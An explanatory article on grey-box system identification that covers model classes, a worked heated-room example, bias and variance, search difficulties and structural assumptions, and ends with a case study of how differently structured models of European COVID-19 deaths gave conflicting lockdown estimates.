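# Grey-box modelling: inferring a hidden mechanism with a model class fixed in advance

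## What black-box, grey-box and white-box modelling mean

Grey-box modelling is a way to infer how a system works inside when an investigator can record only its inputs and outputs. The investigator uses partial knowledge of the mechanism to define a set of candidate models, then uses the recorded data to choose among them. The method is called grey-box because it falls between white-box modelling, which builds a model from theory alone, and black-box modelling, which builds one from data alone. Control engineers developed it for industrial plants such as paper mills and steelworks. People also use the same approach to infer other hidden things from behaviour, such as what an agent believes or wants.

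### The basic vocabulary

The terms come from system identification, the field in which engineers build a mathematical model of a changing system from its observed inputs and outputs. One example in Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* is a tank of water with an electric immersion heater. The *system* is the tank and heater together. The *input* is the measurable thing that acts on the system from outside, here the voltage across the heater, and the *output* is the quantity of interest, here the water temperature. A log with one voltage and one temperature per minute is *black-box data*, because it records only inputs and outputs, not the system's interior.

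An *internal model* is a candidate description of the mechanism that turns the inputs into the outputs. A very simple one for the tank would be that the temperature a minute from now equals 0.98 times the present temperature, plus 0.002 times the present voltage, plus 0.4. With letters in place of the three numbers, that single model becomes a whole family:

T(t+1) = a·T(t) + b·V(t) + c

The family is a *model class*, the set of internal models that the investigator allows before fitting. The letters a, b and c are its *parameters*, the numbers to be estimated from the data, and each choice of values gives one member of the class. Ljung also counts collections such as "all surfaces that are piecewise continuous" as model classes, although no finite list of numbers could index their members.

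*Fitting*, or estimation, means choosing the member of the class that agrees best with the data. The usual yardstick is the sum of squared errors. If θ stands for all the parameters, y(t) for the recorded output at time t, and ŷ(t|θ) for the output that the model gives with those parameter values, then the fitted value is

θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ [y(t) − ŷ(t|θ)]²

*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) lists the data, the set of candidate models and the estimation method as the main components of any such procedure, then adds validation. In validation, the investigator checks the fitted model against fresh data and asks whether it solves the problem at hand. Often it doesn't, and the investigator goes back to try another class or run a better experiment. So when engineers talk of fixing a class in advance, they mean before a given round of fitting, and they often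 revise the class between rounds.

### The three definitions

White-box, grey-box and black-box models differ in where the model class comes from and how much of the final model has to come from the data.

A *white-box model* comes from first principles and has no unknown parameters to estimate. Enqvist notes in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that people sometimes reserve the term for such models, and Schoukens and Ljung point out that building one involves no system identification. Building one for the heater would mean reading the resistance off the label, weighing the water, looking up how fast the tank wall loses heat, and calculating the temperature.

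A *black-box model* has a generic structure that could be used for many unrelated systems, and its parameters have no physical interpretation. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, defines the black-box problem as one in which the measured data are the investigator's only source of information. A feature of the system that never appears in those data will therefore most likely be missing from the model.

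The standard account of *grey-box models* is Ljung's. He argues that an investigator does well to use physical or other insight into the object to shrink the set of candidate models as far as possible, and he calls the resulting sets grey-box. A grey-box model in his sense is therefore a set of models, although engineers also use the term for the single model selected by the fit. His reason for shrinking the set is statistical, a trade-off between two kinds of error.

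Some define grey-box modelling by its procedure, in which the investigator chooses a class of models in advance and then updates that class with black-box data. This describes the work fairly but doesn't distinguish grey-box from black-box modelling, because someone who fits a neural network also chooses a class in advance, namely all the functions that a network of that shape can compute. Ljung's definition adds the missing condition that knowledge about the particular system has narrowed the class.

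Usage differs on how much knowledge, and what kind, makes a model grey-box. Enqvist defines the term narrowly, as a model whose structure comes from first principles and some of whose physical constants are unknown. Aguirre mentions that some authors keep to this restriction, but he accepts any source of information besides the main data set. His examples include separate measurements of the system at rest, known symmetries, and the knowledge that the system shows hysteresis (its output depends on the path by which the input reached its present value). If an engineer fitted a general-purpose polynomial to the heater but forced it to reproduce the resting temperatures from an earlier test, Aguirre would call the result a grey-box model, but under the narrow definition it would be a black-box model with an added constraint.

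*Grey Box Modelling* (Sohlberg and Jacobsen, 2008) follows the wide usage, counting constrained black-box models of this kind as one of the field's five branches. The wide usage seems better for understanding what a fit can reveal, because what matters there is that something other than the data has ruled out candidates, whether or not it was an equation from physics.

In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, Boos, Mälzer and colleagues observe that, with the spread of machine learning, many writers now use white and black to describe how easily a person can follow a model, rather than where its knowledge comes from. The two senses often classify the same model differently. Boos and colleagues propose "human-grey" for a large physical simulation that rests entirely on theory but that nobody can follow, and "data-grey" for a small decision tree that is easy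 to read but comes entirely from data. The older sense, about the source of knowledge, is the relevant one for inferring a hidden mechanism, because a readable model can still be wrong about that mechanism.

### Shades from white to black

Models range continuously from those based purely on theory to those based purely on data, and Ljung names parts of this range after shades of colour. He credits the colour scheme to Ulla Salaneck. Schoukens and Ljung later added shades at both ends.

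*Snow-white* models contain all the known relations between the variables, with a value for every constant, like the heater whose label and weight the engineer looked up. Engineers commonly build the larger ones from software libraries of standard components, which is slow work. If the value of any constant is unknown, the model is *off-white*. An example is a model of two tanks, with water running from the upper one into the lower. Its equations come from physics, and the constants that nobody could measure separately are estimated from data. The narrow definition of grey-box modelling covers little more than off-white models.

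*Smoke-grey* modelling is more relaxed about the physics. Ljung's rule, only half a joke, is that it should need nothing beyond high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes. This is where the immersion heater belongs. A linear model from voltage to temperature, like the one above, will fail, because what warms the water is the heater's power, and power grows with the square of the voltage. Say that 100 volts eventually holds the water 10 degrees above the room. A linear model that fits this result, and also fits the heater when it is off, predicts 20 degrees at 200 volts. The real figure is 40, provided that the resistance stays constant and heat escapes in proportion to the temperature difference. The cure is to square the voltage before fitting:

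T(t+1) = a·T(t) + b·V(t)² + c

The model is still linear in its new input, and the class still has three parameters, which the same least-squares procedure finds. The investigator has contributed one fact about electric heaters. Ljung calls the example trivial but recommends keeping it as a template, because many identification attempts have failed for lack of this kind of thinking.

*Steel-grey* models combine several linear models. An aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, so an engineer can fit a linear model at each of several combinations of speed and altitude, then blend between them in flight. The only physical insight needed is which variables define the operating regimes.

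*Slate-grey* models are built from blocks. Some blocks are linear and have memory, while others apply a fixed nonlinear curve to the signal. A curve followed by a linear block (a Hammerstein model) suits a plant whose control valve can open only so far. The reverse order (a Wiener model) suits a plant whose sensor distorts what it measures. Ljung concedes that the choice of shade may be subjective. If the curve represents a real valve, the model is closer to smoke-grey. But a Wiener model with enough parallel branches can approximate a very wide range of nonlinear systems, and then its blocks need not correspond to anything in the plant.

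With *black* models, the investigator leaves out physical structure and fits a flexible function, such as a neural network, that predicts the next output from past inputs and outputs. Schoukens and Ljung warn that such models closely resemble curve-fitting and may not capture any intrinsic feature of the system. *Pit-black* models don't even use a parameterised function. In the nearest-neighbour method, for instance, the investigator finds the recorded moment most like the present one and uses the output observed then as the prediction. This method still assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes.

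### Where the term came from

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced the word "identification" in 1956 for the problem of finding a black box's input-output relationships by experiment. Gaines recounts in *General System Identification* that engineers already had several names for this problem, including "characterization" and "measurement". Zadeh took three things as given: the box, the inputs it can receive, and a class of models that the investigator knows from prior information to contain a model of the box. The task is to find a member of the class whose responses match those of the box for every possible input.

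So the model class was part of the problem from the start, as was the strong assumption that it contains the right answer. Zadeh kept the class in his 1962 definition, quoted by Gaines (1977) in *System Identification, Approximation and Complexity*, which requires the investigator to determine "a system within a specified class of systems". Gaines complained that system theorists did not seem to have worried much about the philosophical problems of having to choose the class first, and he thought this was an error.

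In the next decade, Åström and Bohlin (1967), in *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records*, brought maximum-likelihood estimation into control engineering. The paper first appeared at a symposium in September 1965. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. As the title indicates, the data could come from a plant's ordinary running. Ljung traces to this paper all the basic themes of what became the field's dominant approach, which is to choose the parameters that give the smallest prediction errors. The paper's models were linear and generic, so they were black-box in the present sense. Åström and Eykhoff (1971), in *System Identification*, already made the choice of model structure depend on the model's purpose and the available prior knowledge.

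From about 1976, engineers also began to look for the best approximation within a model class, rather than assuming, as Zadeh had, that the class contains the true system. Ljung writes that system identification "is really system approximation."

Grey-box modelling was practised before it had a name. Sohlberg and Jacobsen cite a 1991 work by Torsten Bohlin for the idea of a grey zone between white-box and black-box models. By 1995 the term was familiar enough for Jorgensen and Hangos, in *Grey Box Modeling for Control*, to write that it "traditionally" means joining prior and experimental knowledge, either of which may be uncertain. Bohlin's 2006 book, *Practical Grey-box Process Identification*, combines the theory with a software tool and two case studies, from the paper and steel industries. Sohlberg and Jacobsen summarise the idea as "don't estimate what you already know but test your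 knowledge against experimental data", though the second half of this advice is much harder to follow than the first.

### Similar names, and the difference between access and knowledge

Grey system theory, which the Chinese control theorist Deng Julong founded in 1982, is a separate subject from grey-box modelling. In Deng's usage, a system is grey when information about it is incomplete. His best-known technique forecasts a short series of numbers by fitting a simple growth equation to their running total. The equation is the same whatever the numbers measure, so by the definitions above it would count as a small black-box model.

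Software engineers use "grey-box" in another sense. A grey-box tester has seen part of a program's interior, perhaps its design documents or database layout, and uses that knowledge to decide what to test. The colour here describes what the investigator can look at or do, whereas in grey-box modelling it describes where the model comes from, and the investigator may not be able to see the interior at all.

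Access to a system at one level gives knowledge at that level, at least in principle, which is why access and knowledge are easy to confuse. Someone who can run a system on every possible input can learn its complete input-output behaviour, and someone who can open it up can learn how it works. It is harder to use access at one level to gain knowledge at another. For example, complete black-box access is not enough by itself to identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can behave identically.

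Sohlberg and Jacobsen describe a case in which engineers inferred what was happening inside a process from the outside. In a steelworks, strip leaves a bath of hydrochloric acid and passes through a row of rinsing tanks. After each tank, a pair of rubber-covered rolls squeezes off the liquid. As the rolls wear, more acid gets past them. The engineers wrote down the balance of liquid and acid in each tank and added a formula for the leakage past each pair of rolls, which depended on the strip's speed, width and thickness and on some unknown constants. They then estimated those constants with a filter that runs alongside the process. From the estimates, they could tell the operators which rolls to replace at the next planned stop. Through the modelling, they also found that the strip's thickness affects the process, which nobody had known when the project began.

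Someone can also have full access to a system without understanding it. For example, a programmer who has the complete source code of an unfamiliar program, with every meaningful name replaced by a random string, can trace each step of the computation and still be unable to tell what any part of it is for.

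## How fixing the model class narrows the inference

Black-box data alone cannot single out a mechanism, so the model class must rule out some of the candidates. A heated room is a convenient example of how much this narrows the inference, because its physics can be written on one line.

### A heated room

Suppose an investigator records the temperature T inside a room, the temperature Ta outside, and the heating power P. The room stores heat, and heat leaks through the walls at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between inside and outside:

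C · dT/dt = (Ta − T)/R + P

The two parameters are the *heat capacity* C, which is the energy that warms the room by one degree, and the *thermal resistance* R, which is the temperature difference that drives one kilowatt through the walls. Building engineers still use this equation. In *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026) fitted it, with an added term for sunshine, to eight simulated and three real buildings.

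Let R be 5 K/kW and C be 2 kWh/K. With a steady 2 kW of heating, the room stops warming once the walls leak 2 kW, which happens when T − Ta = 5 × 2 = 10 K. C affects only how quickly the room approaches this final temperature. If D is the gap between the present temperature and the final one, the equation becomes dD/dt = −D/(RC), so the gap shrinks exponentially with a time constant of RC = 10 hours. After 10 hours about 37% of the gap remains, so a room that started at the outdoor temperature has warmed by 6.3 K.

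The investigator's log has one reading per hour, so the equation has to step from one reading to the next. If the power and the outdoor temperature stay constant during the hour, the gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/10), and the next temperature T′ is

T′ = a·T + b·P + c·Ta

where a = e^(−1/RC) ≈ 0.905, b = R(1 − a) ≈ 0.476 and c = 1 − a ≈ 0.095. Yu, Ljung and Verhaegen (2016), in *Gray Box Identification of State-Space Models Using Difference of Convex Programming*, give the general formulas for this conversion, which also assume constant inputs between readings.

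### A surface inside a larger space

Someone who knew nothing about heat could still write the hourly equation as a generic linear rule and fit a, b and c to the data. This black-box class has one member for every triple of numbers, so it fills a three-dimensional space. The physics allows only triples where c = 1 − a, a is between 0 and 1, and b is positive, and these form part of a plane in that space. The same holds for larger linear systems. Ljung and Chen, in *Convexity Issues in System Identification*, describe a physical model, once converted to discrete readings, as "a particular parameterization of the general linear model". MathWorks' documentation page *Supported Grey-Box Models* calls constraints like c = 1 − a "couplings between parameters".

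The constraint means that if the heater is off and the room is as warm as the air outside, no heat flows and the room's temperature stays the same. With P = 0 and T = Ta, the hourly equation gives T′ = (a + c)·T, which equals T only if a + c = 1. A black-box fit to noisy data will usually violate this constraint slightly. For example, if the fit gives a = 0.90, b = 0.476 and c = 0.11, the model predicts that an unheated room settles at 22 °C when it is a steady 20 °C outside.

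The same fit also gives two estimates of how fast the room loses heat. Keeping the room one degree warmer takes (1 − a)/b = 0.21 kW of extra power, but keeping it at the same temperature when it is one degree colder outside takes c/b = 0.23 kW. In the physical model, both equal 1/R. Bacher and Delff (2014) had this problem in *IEA Common Exercise 4* with a small test box in Almería, Spain. Their black-box model gave one value for each of the two temperatures, and they had to weight and combine the values to get a single figure of about 4 watts per degree.

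R and C also have the advantage of not depending on how often the investigator reads the thermometer. For the room, a is 0.905 with hourly readings but 0.983 with ten-minute readings. In Bacher and Delff's black-box models, even the number of coefficients changed, from 10 with half-hourly data to 22 with ten-minute data.

The narrowing matters most when the data are poor. Suppose it was 0 °C outside throughout the record. The term c·Ta was then always zero, so a black-box fit cannot estimate c. A grey-box fit estimates a from how the room cools, and a determines c. The investigator can then predict the room's temperature on a 15 °C day, although the record contains no such day. The prediction will be good if the room obeys the equation, but it relies on the physics and cannot be checked against the record.

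### Fitting the room

The first step is to choose the structure, meaning which temperatures and heat flows the model includes. A single temperature may be too few, because heavy walls also store heat. Bacher and Madsen (2011), in *Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings*, started with one temperature for a single-storey 120 m² building. In each round they fitted every small extension of the current model and kept the one with the most significant improvement. Their largest candidate had separate temperatures for the sensor, the indoor air, the interior walls and furniture, the heaters, and the building's outer shell. They stopped when no extension passed a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, which compares how probable the data are under the smaller and the larger model and allows for the larger one's extra parameters.

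Next, the investigator uses the hourly equation, with trial values of R and C, to predict each reading from the one before. *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification* (Ljung, 2007) distinguishes this from simulation, in which the model gets only the inputs and starts each step from its own previous output. Simulation is the harder test. With 2 kW of heating, even a cold room warms by less than 1 K in the first hour, so a model that just repeats the last reading can seem accurate at one-hour prediction, but it gives a flat line when simulated over a week.

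The investigator then searches for the R and C that minimise the sum of squared errors or maximise the likelihood. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with constant variance, the two criteria pick the same values. Whether to use prediction errors or simulation errors depends on where the noise comes from.

*Measurement noise* is error in the reading, such as a thermometer showing 20.3 °C when the room is at 20.0 °C. It does not affect the room itself. *Process noise* is an unrecorded disturbance to the room, such as an open window or the body heat of visitors, and its effects last. If an open window cools the room by 1 K, the room is still 0.9 K colder an hour later and nearly 0.4 K colder after ten hours.

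If there is only process noise, every reading is exact, and the investigator should predict each hour from the reading before. If there is only measurement noise, simulation is better, because restarting from each reading brings that reading's error into the next prediction. Assuming the wrong kind of noise distorts the parameter estimates. An investigator who treats noisy readings as exact will tend to underestimate a, and the time constant is sensitive to a. An estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.905 would shorten the time constant from 10 hours to about 6.

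Real records usually contain both kinds of noise. Bacher and Madsen handled them with a *Kalman filter*, which keeps a running estimate of the true temperature and corrects it after each reading by an amount that depends on the relative sizes of the two noises. The filter computes the probability of each reading given all the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. Dutra (2014), in *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation in Stochastic Differential Equations*, points out that process noise can also represent simplifications in the physics. This is useful but a little risky, because an investigator may attribute the effects of a missing part of the mechanism to chance.

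The last step is validation. Bacher and Madsen checked whether the remaining errors looked like *white noise*, in which no error helps to predict the next. They also checked whether the estimates made physical sense and stayed roughly the same from one model to the next. Ljung puts more weight on testing the model against fresh data, and warns that a model with even a few adjustable parameters can fit the data used to estimate it without being right.

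### Bias and variance

Suppose the investigator could record the same week many times, with new noise each time, and fit the model to each record. The estimates would scatter around an average. *Variance* measures the scatter, and *bias* is the gap between the average and the truth. Ljung splits the expected squared error into these two parts:

E(S − m̂)² = (S − m*)² + E(m̂ − m*)²

Here S is the true value of some property of the system, m̂ is the estimate, and m* is the average estimate. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A more flexible class usually has less bias, because one of its members comes closer to the truth. It also has more variance, because it can follow the noise more closely. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, but the bias from a restricted class remains however long the record gets.

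In a made-up example, a grey-box class has 2 parameters and a squared bias of 0.02, and a black-box class has 10 parameters and no bias. In a linear least-squares problem with a noise variance of 1, the average variance of the fitted values is d/N, for d parameters and N observations. The total errors are 0.02 + 2/N for the grey-box class and 10/N for the black-box class. With 100 observations, the grey-box error is 0.04 and the black-box error is 0.10. The errors are equal at 400 observations, and beyond that the black-box class does better.

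A small model class needs less data as long as it contains a good approximation, even if it doesn't contain the true model. Raisch and colleagues saw something like this in their three real buildings, where the physical models predicted better than a neural network after 12 or 24 days of data, but the network predicted better after 48. In their simulated buildings, the network predicted better throughout. This is less reassuring for someone who wants to know the mechanism than for someone who only wants predictions, because a false model can predict best.

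The difference in data requirements grows quickly when the black-box class is nonlinear. Ljung illustrates this by dividing the range of every variable into ten steps. Five inputs and one output give a million cells, and almost any real record leaves most of them empty. The data barely constrain a flexible function in the empty cells, whereas two numbers determine the room equation over its whole range.

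The investigator cannot really repeat the week, but a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates how much worse a fitted model will do on new data:

expected squared error on new data ≈ (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) × squared error on the data used for fitting

The factor depends only on the ratio of parameters to observations.

| Parameters | 20 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
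|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (grey-box room) | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
| 3 (black-box room) | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1.006 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.22 | 1.02 |

For the room, then, the constraint c = 1 − a helps little once the investigator has a few days of hourly readings. Physical knowledge helps much more when it replaces ten or a hundred free coefficients with two. The factor also assumes that the new data come from the same conditions as the old, so a value of 1.04 from a winter record may not hold in a heatwave.

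### Probability zero outside the class

An investigator can also impose the physics partially, for example by *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the squared error for parameter values that seem unlikely before seeing the data. Ljung and Chen show that, with Gaussian noise and a suitable penalty, the resulting estimate is the most probable parameter value given the data and a Gaussian prior belief. For the room, the investigator could leave a, b and c free and penalise (a + c − 1)². With no penalty, this gives the black-box fit. As the penalty's weight increases, the estimate moves towards the surface a + c = 1, and in the limit it becomes the grey-box fit.

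Fixing the class in advance is therefore like assigning a prior probability of zero to every mechanism outside it. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the prior odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose the investigator allows a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the room lies off the surface, and the data are a million times more probable if it does. The odds that it does are then about 1,000 to 1. If the investigator had started with a probability of zero, no amount of data could have raised it.

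Unlike the grey-box prior, which gives zero probability to entire regions, a smooth prior over all three numbers gives some probability to every region around any given triple, however small the region. An investigator with enough data can therefore still converge on that triple, even though the smooth prior also gives any single triple zero probability.

Few investigators believe in their class this literally. If validation goes badly, they pick another class, though no calculation within the old one could have shown that they should. Until then, they can conclude only that R is about 5 K/kW if the room obeys this equation. If it doesn't, more data only make the fit converge on whichever member of the class predicts best.

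### Searching for the best fit

A smaller class can be harder to search. In one-hour predictions from the black-box equation, a, b and c enter linearly, so the squared error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, which least squares finds directly. R and C enter through an exponential. The room is still easy, because putting c = 1 − a into the hourly equation gives

T′ − Ta = a·(T − Ta) + b·P

which is linear in a and b. The investigator finds these by least squares and then computes R = b/(1 − a) and C = −1/(R ln a), with time in hours.

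This trick stops working when the model includes an unmeasured quantity, such as the wall temperature in Raisch and colleagues' second model, which has five parameters. The squared error for such models can have many minima. The usual algorithms start from a guess and adjust the parameters in steps to reduce the error, so they can get stuck at a *local minimum*, where no small change improves the fit but a better fit exists elsewhere.

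Searches often miss the best fit. Ljung reports that for third-order linear grey-box models (those with three internal variables, such as three temperatures) with six physical parameters, searches from random starting points reached the best fit between 0% and 18% of the time. In *Avoiding Local Maxima in ML Estimation*, Ljung (2017) describes such tests, which he ran with Pablo Parrilo. They took systems with known parameters, treated some as unknown, and started the search from 100 random points. For most fifth-order systems with ten unknowns, fewer than 2% of the searches ended at the true values. At a 2% success rate, an investigator needs about 150 starts for a 95% chance of at least one success. With a real system, the true values are unknown, so the investigator can't be sure that the best of 150 results is the best fit.

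A good initial guess helps, and physical parameters are easier to guess than generic coefficients. Raisch and colleagues cite a study by Blum and colleagues in which narrow starting ranges for the parameters gave half the prediction error of wide ones. But getting narrow ranges requires analysing the particular building carefully.

Another remedy is to start with the larger class and fit a general linear black-box model, which can be done reliably without a starting guess. The investigator can then look for physical parameters that reproduce the fitted model. This second step also has local minima, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with a sequence of problems that have no local minima besides the global one. Ljung reports that in tests on fifth-order systems, starting values from a method of this kind raised the success rate from 22% to 88% with six unknowns, but only from 2% to 20% with ten.

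Sometimes algebra removes the difficulty altogether. Ljung gives an example with two parameters, based on the Michaelis–Menten equation for the speed of enzyme reactions:

dy/dt = θ₁·y/(θ₂ + y) − y + u

The squared error has many local minima, however small the noise. But multiplying both sides by θ₂ + y makes the equation linear in θ₁ and θ₂, so least squares can estimate them. Ljung and Torkel Glad proved that a similar rearrangement exists for every model structure whose parameters ideal data would determine uniquely. For large models the algebra may take too long, and with noisy data the investigator has to estimate rates of change, which can bias the result.

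Searching for the best parameters can take considerable computing time. Raisch and colleagues compared their own method, in which a neural network proposes the physical parameters, with a conventional genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of trial solutions and recombines the best. The genetic algorithm took an average of 5 hours and 18 minutes per starting point, and their own method took 12 minutes. Gaikwad, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Building Thermal Dynamics Models and Estimation Methods for Grid-Edge Applications*, fitted physical models of a simulated house and a small simulated office to between 3 and 21 days of data. Beyond 7 days the results did not improve significantly, and the search often failed to converge. So when a model with several hidden temperatures fits badly, the class may be wrong, or the search may have stopped at a local minimum rather than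 the best fit.

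## Which assumptions a model class brings with it

A *structural assumption* is a claim about the system that is built into every member of a model class, so fitting cannot correct it if it is false. Aguirre thinks the choice of model class probably gets less attention than any other step in system identification, and notes that people tend to use the class they already know. They have also stopped noticing the assumptions of a class they know well.

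### Seven kinds of structural assumption

The easiest assumptions to see concern *which variables exist*. The room equation has one temperature. Modellers have to name the variables they include, but they seldom list the ones they leave out. If heavy walls store heat separately, the air warms quickly at first and then slowly for days as the walls warm. A model with one temperature can't reproduce both phases, so the fitted time constant is short when the data cover a few hours and long when they cover a few weeks.

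A class also fixes *which variables influence which*. In the room equation, the heating affects the temperature but not the other way round. With a thermostat, each affects the other. If visitors keep opening the door, the log will show the most heating when the room is coldest, and an investigator who only compares power with temperature may conclude that the heater cools the room. Modellers often draw the influences they include as arrows, but a missing arrow is easy to overlook. They may discover the mistake only when somebody sets the heater by hand.

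Modellers always state *the form of the equations*, but they don't always present it as an assumption that could be false. The room equation assumes that heat escapes in proportion to the temperature difference. Air leaks through gaps faster when the difference is larger, so a draughty room loses disproportionately more heat in cold weather. The estimated R will then be lower in January than in October, and the errors will vary with the outdoor temperature. In a model of a person, the assumption that people choose rationally is also an assumption about the form of the equations.

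*What stays constant over time* usually goes unmentioned. The only sign that R and C are assumed constant is that they have no time index. Aguirre remarks that physical systems typically change over time, and advises keeping a test short enough that the change doesn't matter. Suppose a leaking roof soaks the insulation halfway through a record, and R drops from 5 to 4 K/kW. With 2 kW of heating, the room is 10 K warmer than outdoors before the leak and 8 K warmer after it. A single R fitted to the whole record would be 4.5 K/kW, which is wrong for both halves. The model's predictions would be 1 K too low in the first half and 1 K too high in the second. Fitting the two halves separately would reveal the change.

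Papers generally state *how the noise behaves*, although the choice may be no more than the software's default. A common assumption is that errors are independent. If each hourly error instead retains 90% of the previous one, 100 readings estimate an average about as precisely as 5 independent ones would. The estimate may be fine, but an investigator who assumes independence will report a margin of error less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

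The assumption about *how the measurements relate to the hidden state* is easier to miss, because people call the thermometer reading "the temperature". Suppose the thermometer hangs above the radiator and reads 0.5 K too high for every kilowatt of heating. At a steady 2 kW, it shows the room 11 K warmer than outdoors, when the true difference is 10 K. The fit then gives R = 5.5 K/kW instead of 5 K/kW, and nothing about it looks wrong.

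The last kind of assumption is about *which inputs are absent*. It is probably the hardest to notice, because there is no written term for a reader to question.

### Half a kilowatt of sunlight

In the steady state, the room equation reduces to T − Ta = R·P. Suppose that whenever the heater runs at 2 kW, the sun adds another 0.5 kW through a window, and nobody records it. The room receives 2.5 kW and settles at 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 K above the outdoor temperature. The investigator knows only about the 2 kW, and calculates

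R = 12.5 / 2 = 6.25 K/kW

The true value is 5, so the walls look 25% better insulated than they are.

The error also affects the estimated heat capacity. After dark, with the heater off, the room cools with its true time constant of 10 hours. The time constant is RC, so the investigator gets C = 10/6.25 = 1.6 kWh/K instead of 2.

If the sunlight always amounts to a quarter of the heating, the model with these two wrong values reproduces every reading exactly. More data from the same conditions will make the investigator more confident in 6.25. The model's predictions become wrong when the conditions change. On a dull day, 2 kW warms the room by 10 K, not the predicted 12.5 K. Someone who used the model to choose a heater to keep the room 20 K warmer than outdoors would buy a 3.2 kW heater instead of the 4 kW one required.

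A constant 0.5 kW of sunlight would be much easier to detect. The steady-state calculation would give R = 7.5 with the heater at 1 kW and about 5.6 with it at 4 kW, and a wall resistance that changes with the heater setting should make the investigator suspicious. An omitted input biases the estimate without being noticed when it rises and falls with an input that the investigator recorded.

### A model of COVID-19 deaths

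This happened on a much larger scale in the spring of 2020. Within a few weeks, European governments closed schools, banned public events and ordered lockdowns, while many people also began to stay at home voluntarily. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (*Nature*, 2020), Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues tried to infer the effects of the government measures from daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May.

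The hidden quantity is the *reproduction number* R(t), the average number of people whom each infected person infects. (It has nothing to do with the thermal resistance R.) In outline, the model for one country is

R(t) = R₀ · exp(−α₁I₁(t) − … − α₆I₆(t) − β·I*(t))

infections(t) = S(t) · R(t) · Σ infections(s) · g(t − s)

deaths(t) = F · Σ infections(s) · π(t − s)

where the sums run over all earlier days s. In the first equation, R₀ is the reproduction number before any measures. Each I is 0 until a measure begins and 1 afterwards, and the matching α says how strongly that measure cuts transmission in every country. There are five measures, plus a sixth indicator for the start of the first one, whatever it was. I* marks the country's last measure, usually the lockdown, and β lets the effect of that measure differ between countries.

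The second equation calculates new infections from earlier ones. S(t) is the share of the population not yet infected, and g describes how long people take to infect others. The third equation calculates deaths from infections, using the share of infected people who die, F, and the delay from infection to death, π. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), which describes a slightly earlier version of the model, takes g, F and π largely from previous studies. The mean delay from infection to death was about 23 days.

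The class makes assumptions of all seven kinds:

| Kind | Assumption in the model |
|---|---|
| Variables | One reproduction number per country, with no regional differences |
| Influences | Measures change transmission, but the state of the epidemic does not change the measures |
| Form of equations | Each measure multiplies R(t) by a fixed factor, at once |
| Absent inputs | Voluntary changes in behaviour, and infections from abroad |
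| Constancy | A measure works equally well at all times and, except for the last one, in all countries |
| Noise | Random scatter in the daily deaths, but none in transmission |
| Measurement | Reported deaths follow infections at a known rate and with a known delay |

In the fit, the average reproduction number fell by 82%, from about 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 on 4 May. The estimated reduction from lockdown alone was 81%, with a 95% credible interval of 75% to 87% (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right). Flaxman and colleagues could not separate the effects of the other measures, which came too close together. They also estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths.

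According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had accessed the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state used it in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

### Other structures, same deaths

Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet deaths there fell too. One group of critics, writing in *Nature*, reran the original code and found that the model attributed this fall to the ban on public events. The ban's estimated effect was a 71% cut in transmission in Sweden but less than 2% in the other ten countries. The term β made this difference possible, because the ban was Sweden's last measure. When the critics removed the term, the model no longer fitted the Swedish deaths well.

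The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. This was open to doubt, because Sweden had moved older students to online teaching but kept younger children in school, and had limited gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 on 29 March. Whichever measure they put last came out as responsible for most of the fall. The critics did not dispute that the measures together had slowed the virus, but they disputed that these data could show how much each one had contributed. This is a problem of identifiability, which the way the model was built had hidden.

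Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, replaced the equation for R(t) altogether. The Imperial team had used another model for the United States, in which transmission depends on how much people move around, as recorded by Google from visits to shops, workplaces and stations. This mobility model has no terms for government measures. Chin and colleagues fitted both models to the same European deaths and compared the reproduction numbers around the start of lockdown:

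| Country | *Nature* model, day before | *Nature* model, at lockdown | Mobility model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the *Nature* model, lockdown cut transmission by an average of 80%. In the mobility model, of the ten countries that locked down, four already had a reproduction number below 1 at lockdown, and three more had one between 1.0 and 1.3. But the two models' fits to the daily deaths looked much the same. The mobility model did somewhat better on one standard score that rewards predictive accuracy and penalises flexibility (5,627 against 5,658, where lower is better).

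A third model, which included both mobility and measures, produced different results again. With data up to 5 May, only mobility and the ban on public events had effects clearly different from zero, but lockdown did too when the data ran to 12 July. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were "grossly exaggerated". The version published in 2021 has a blunter title, *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent*.

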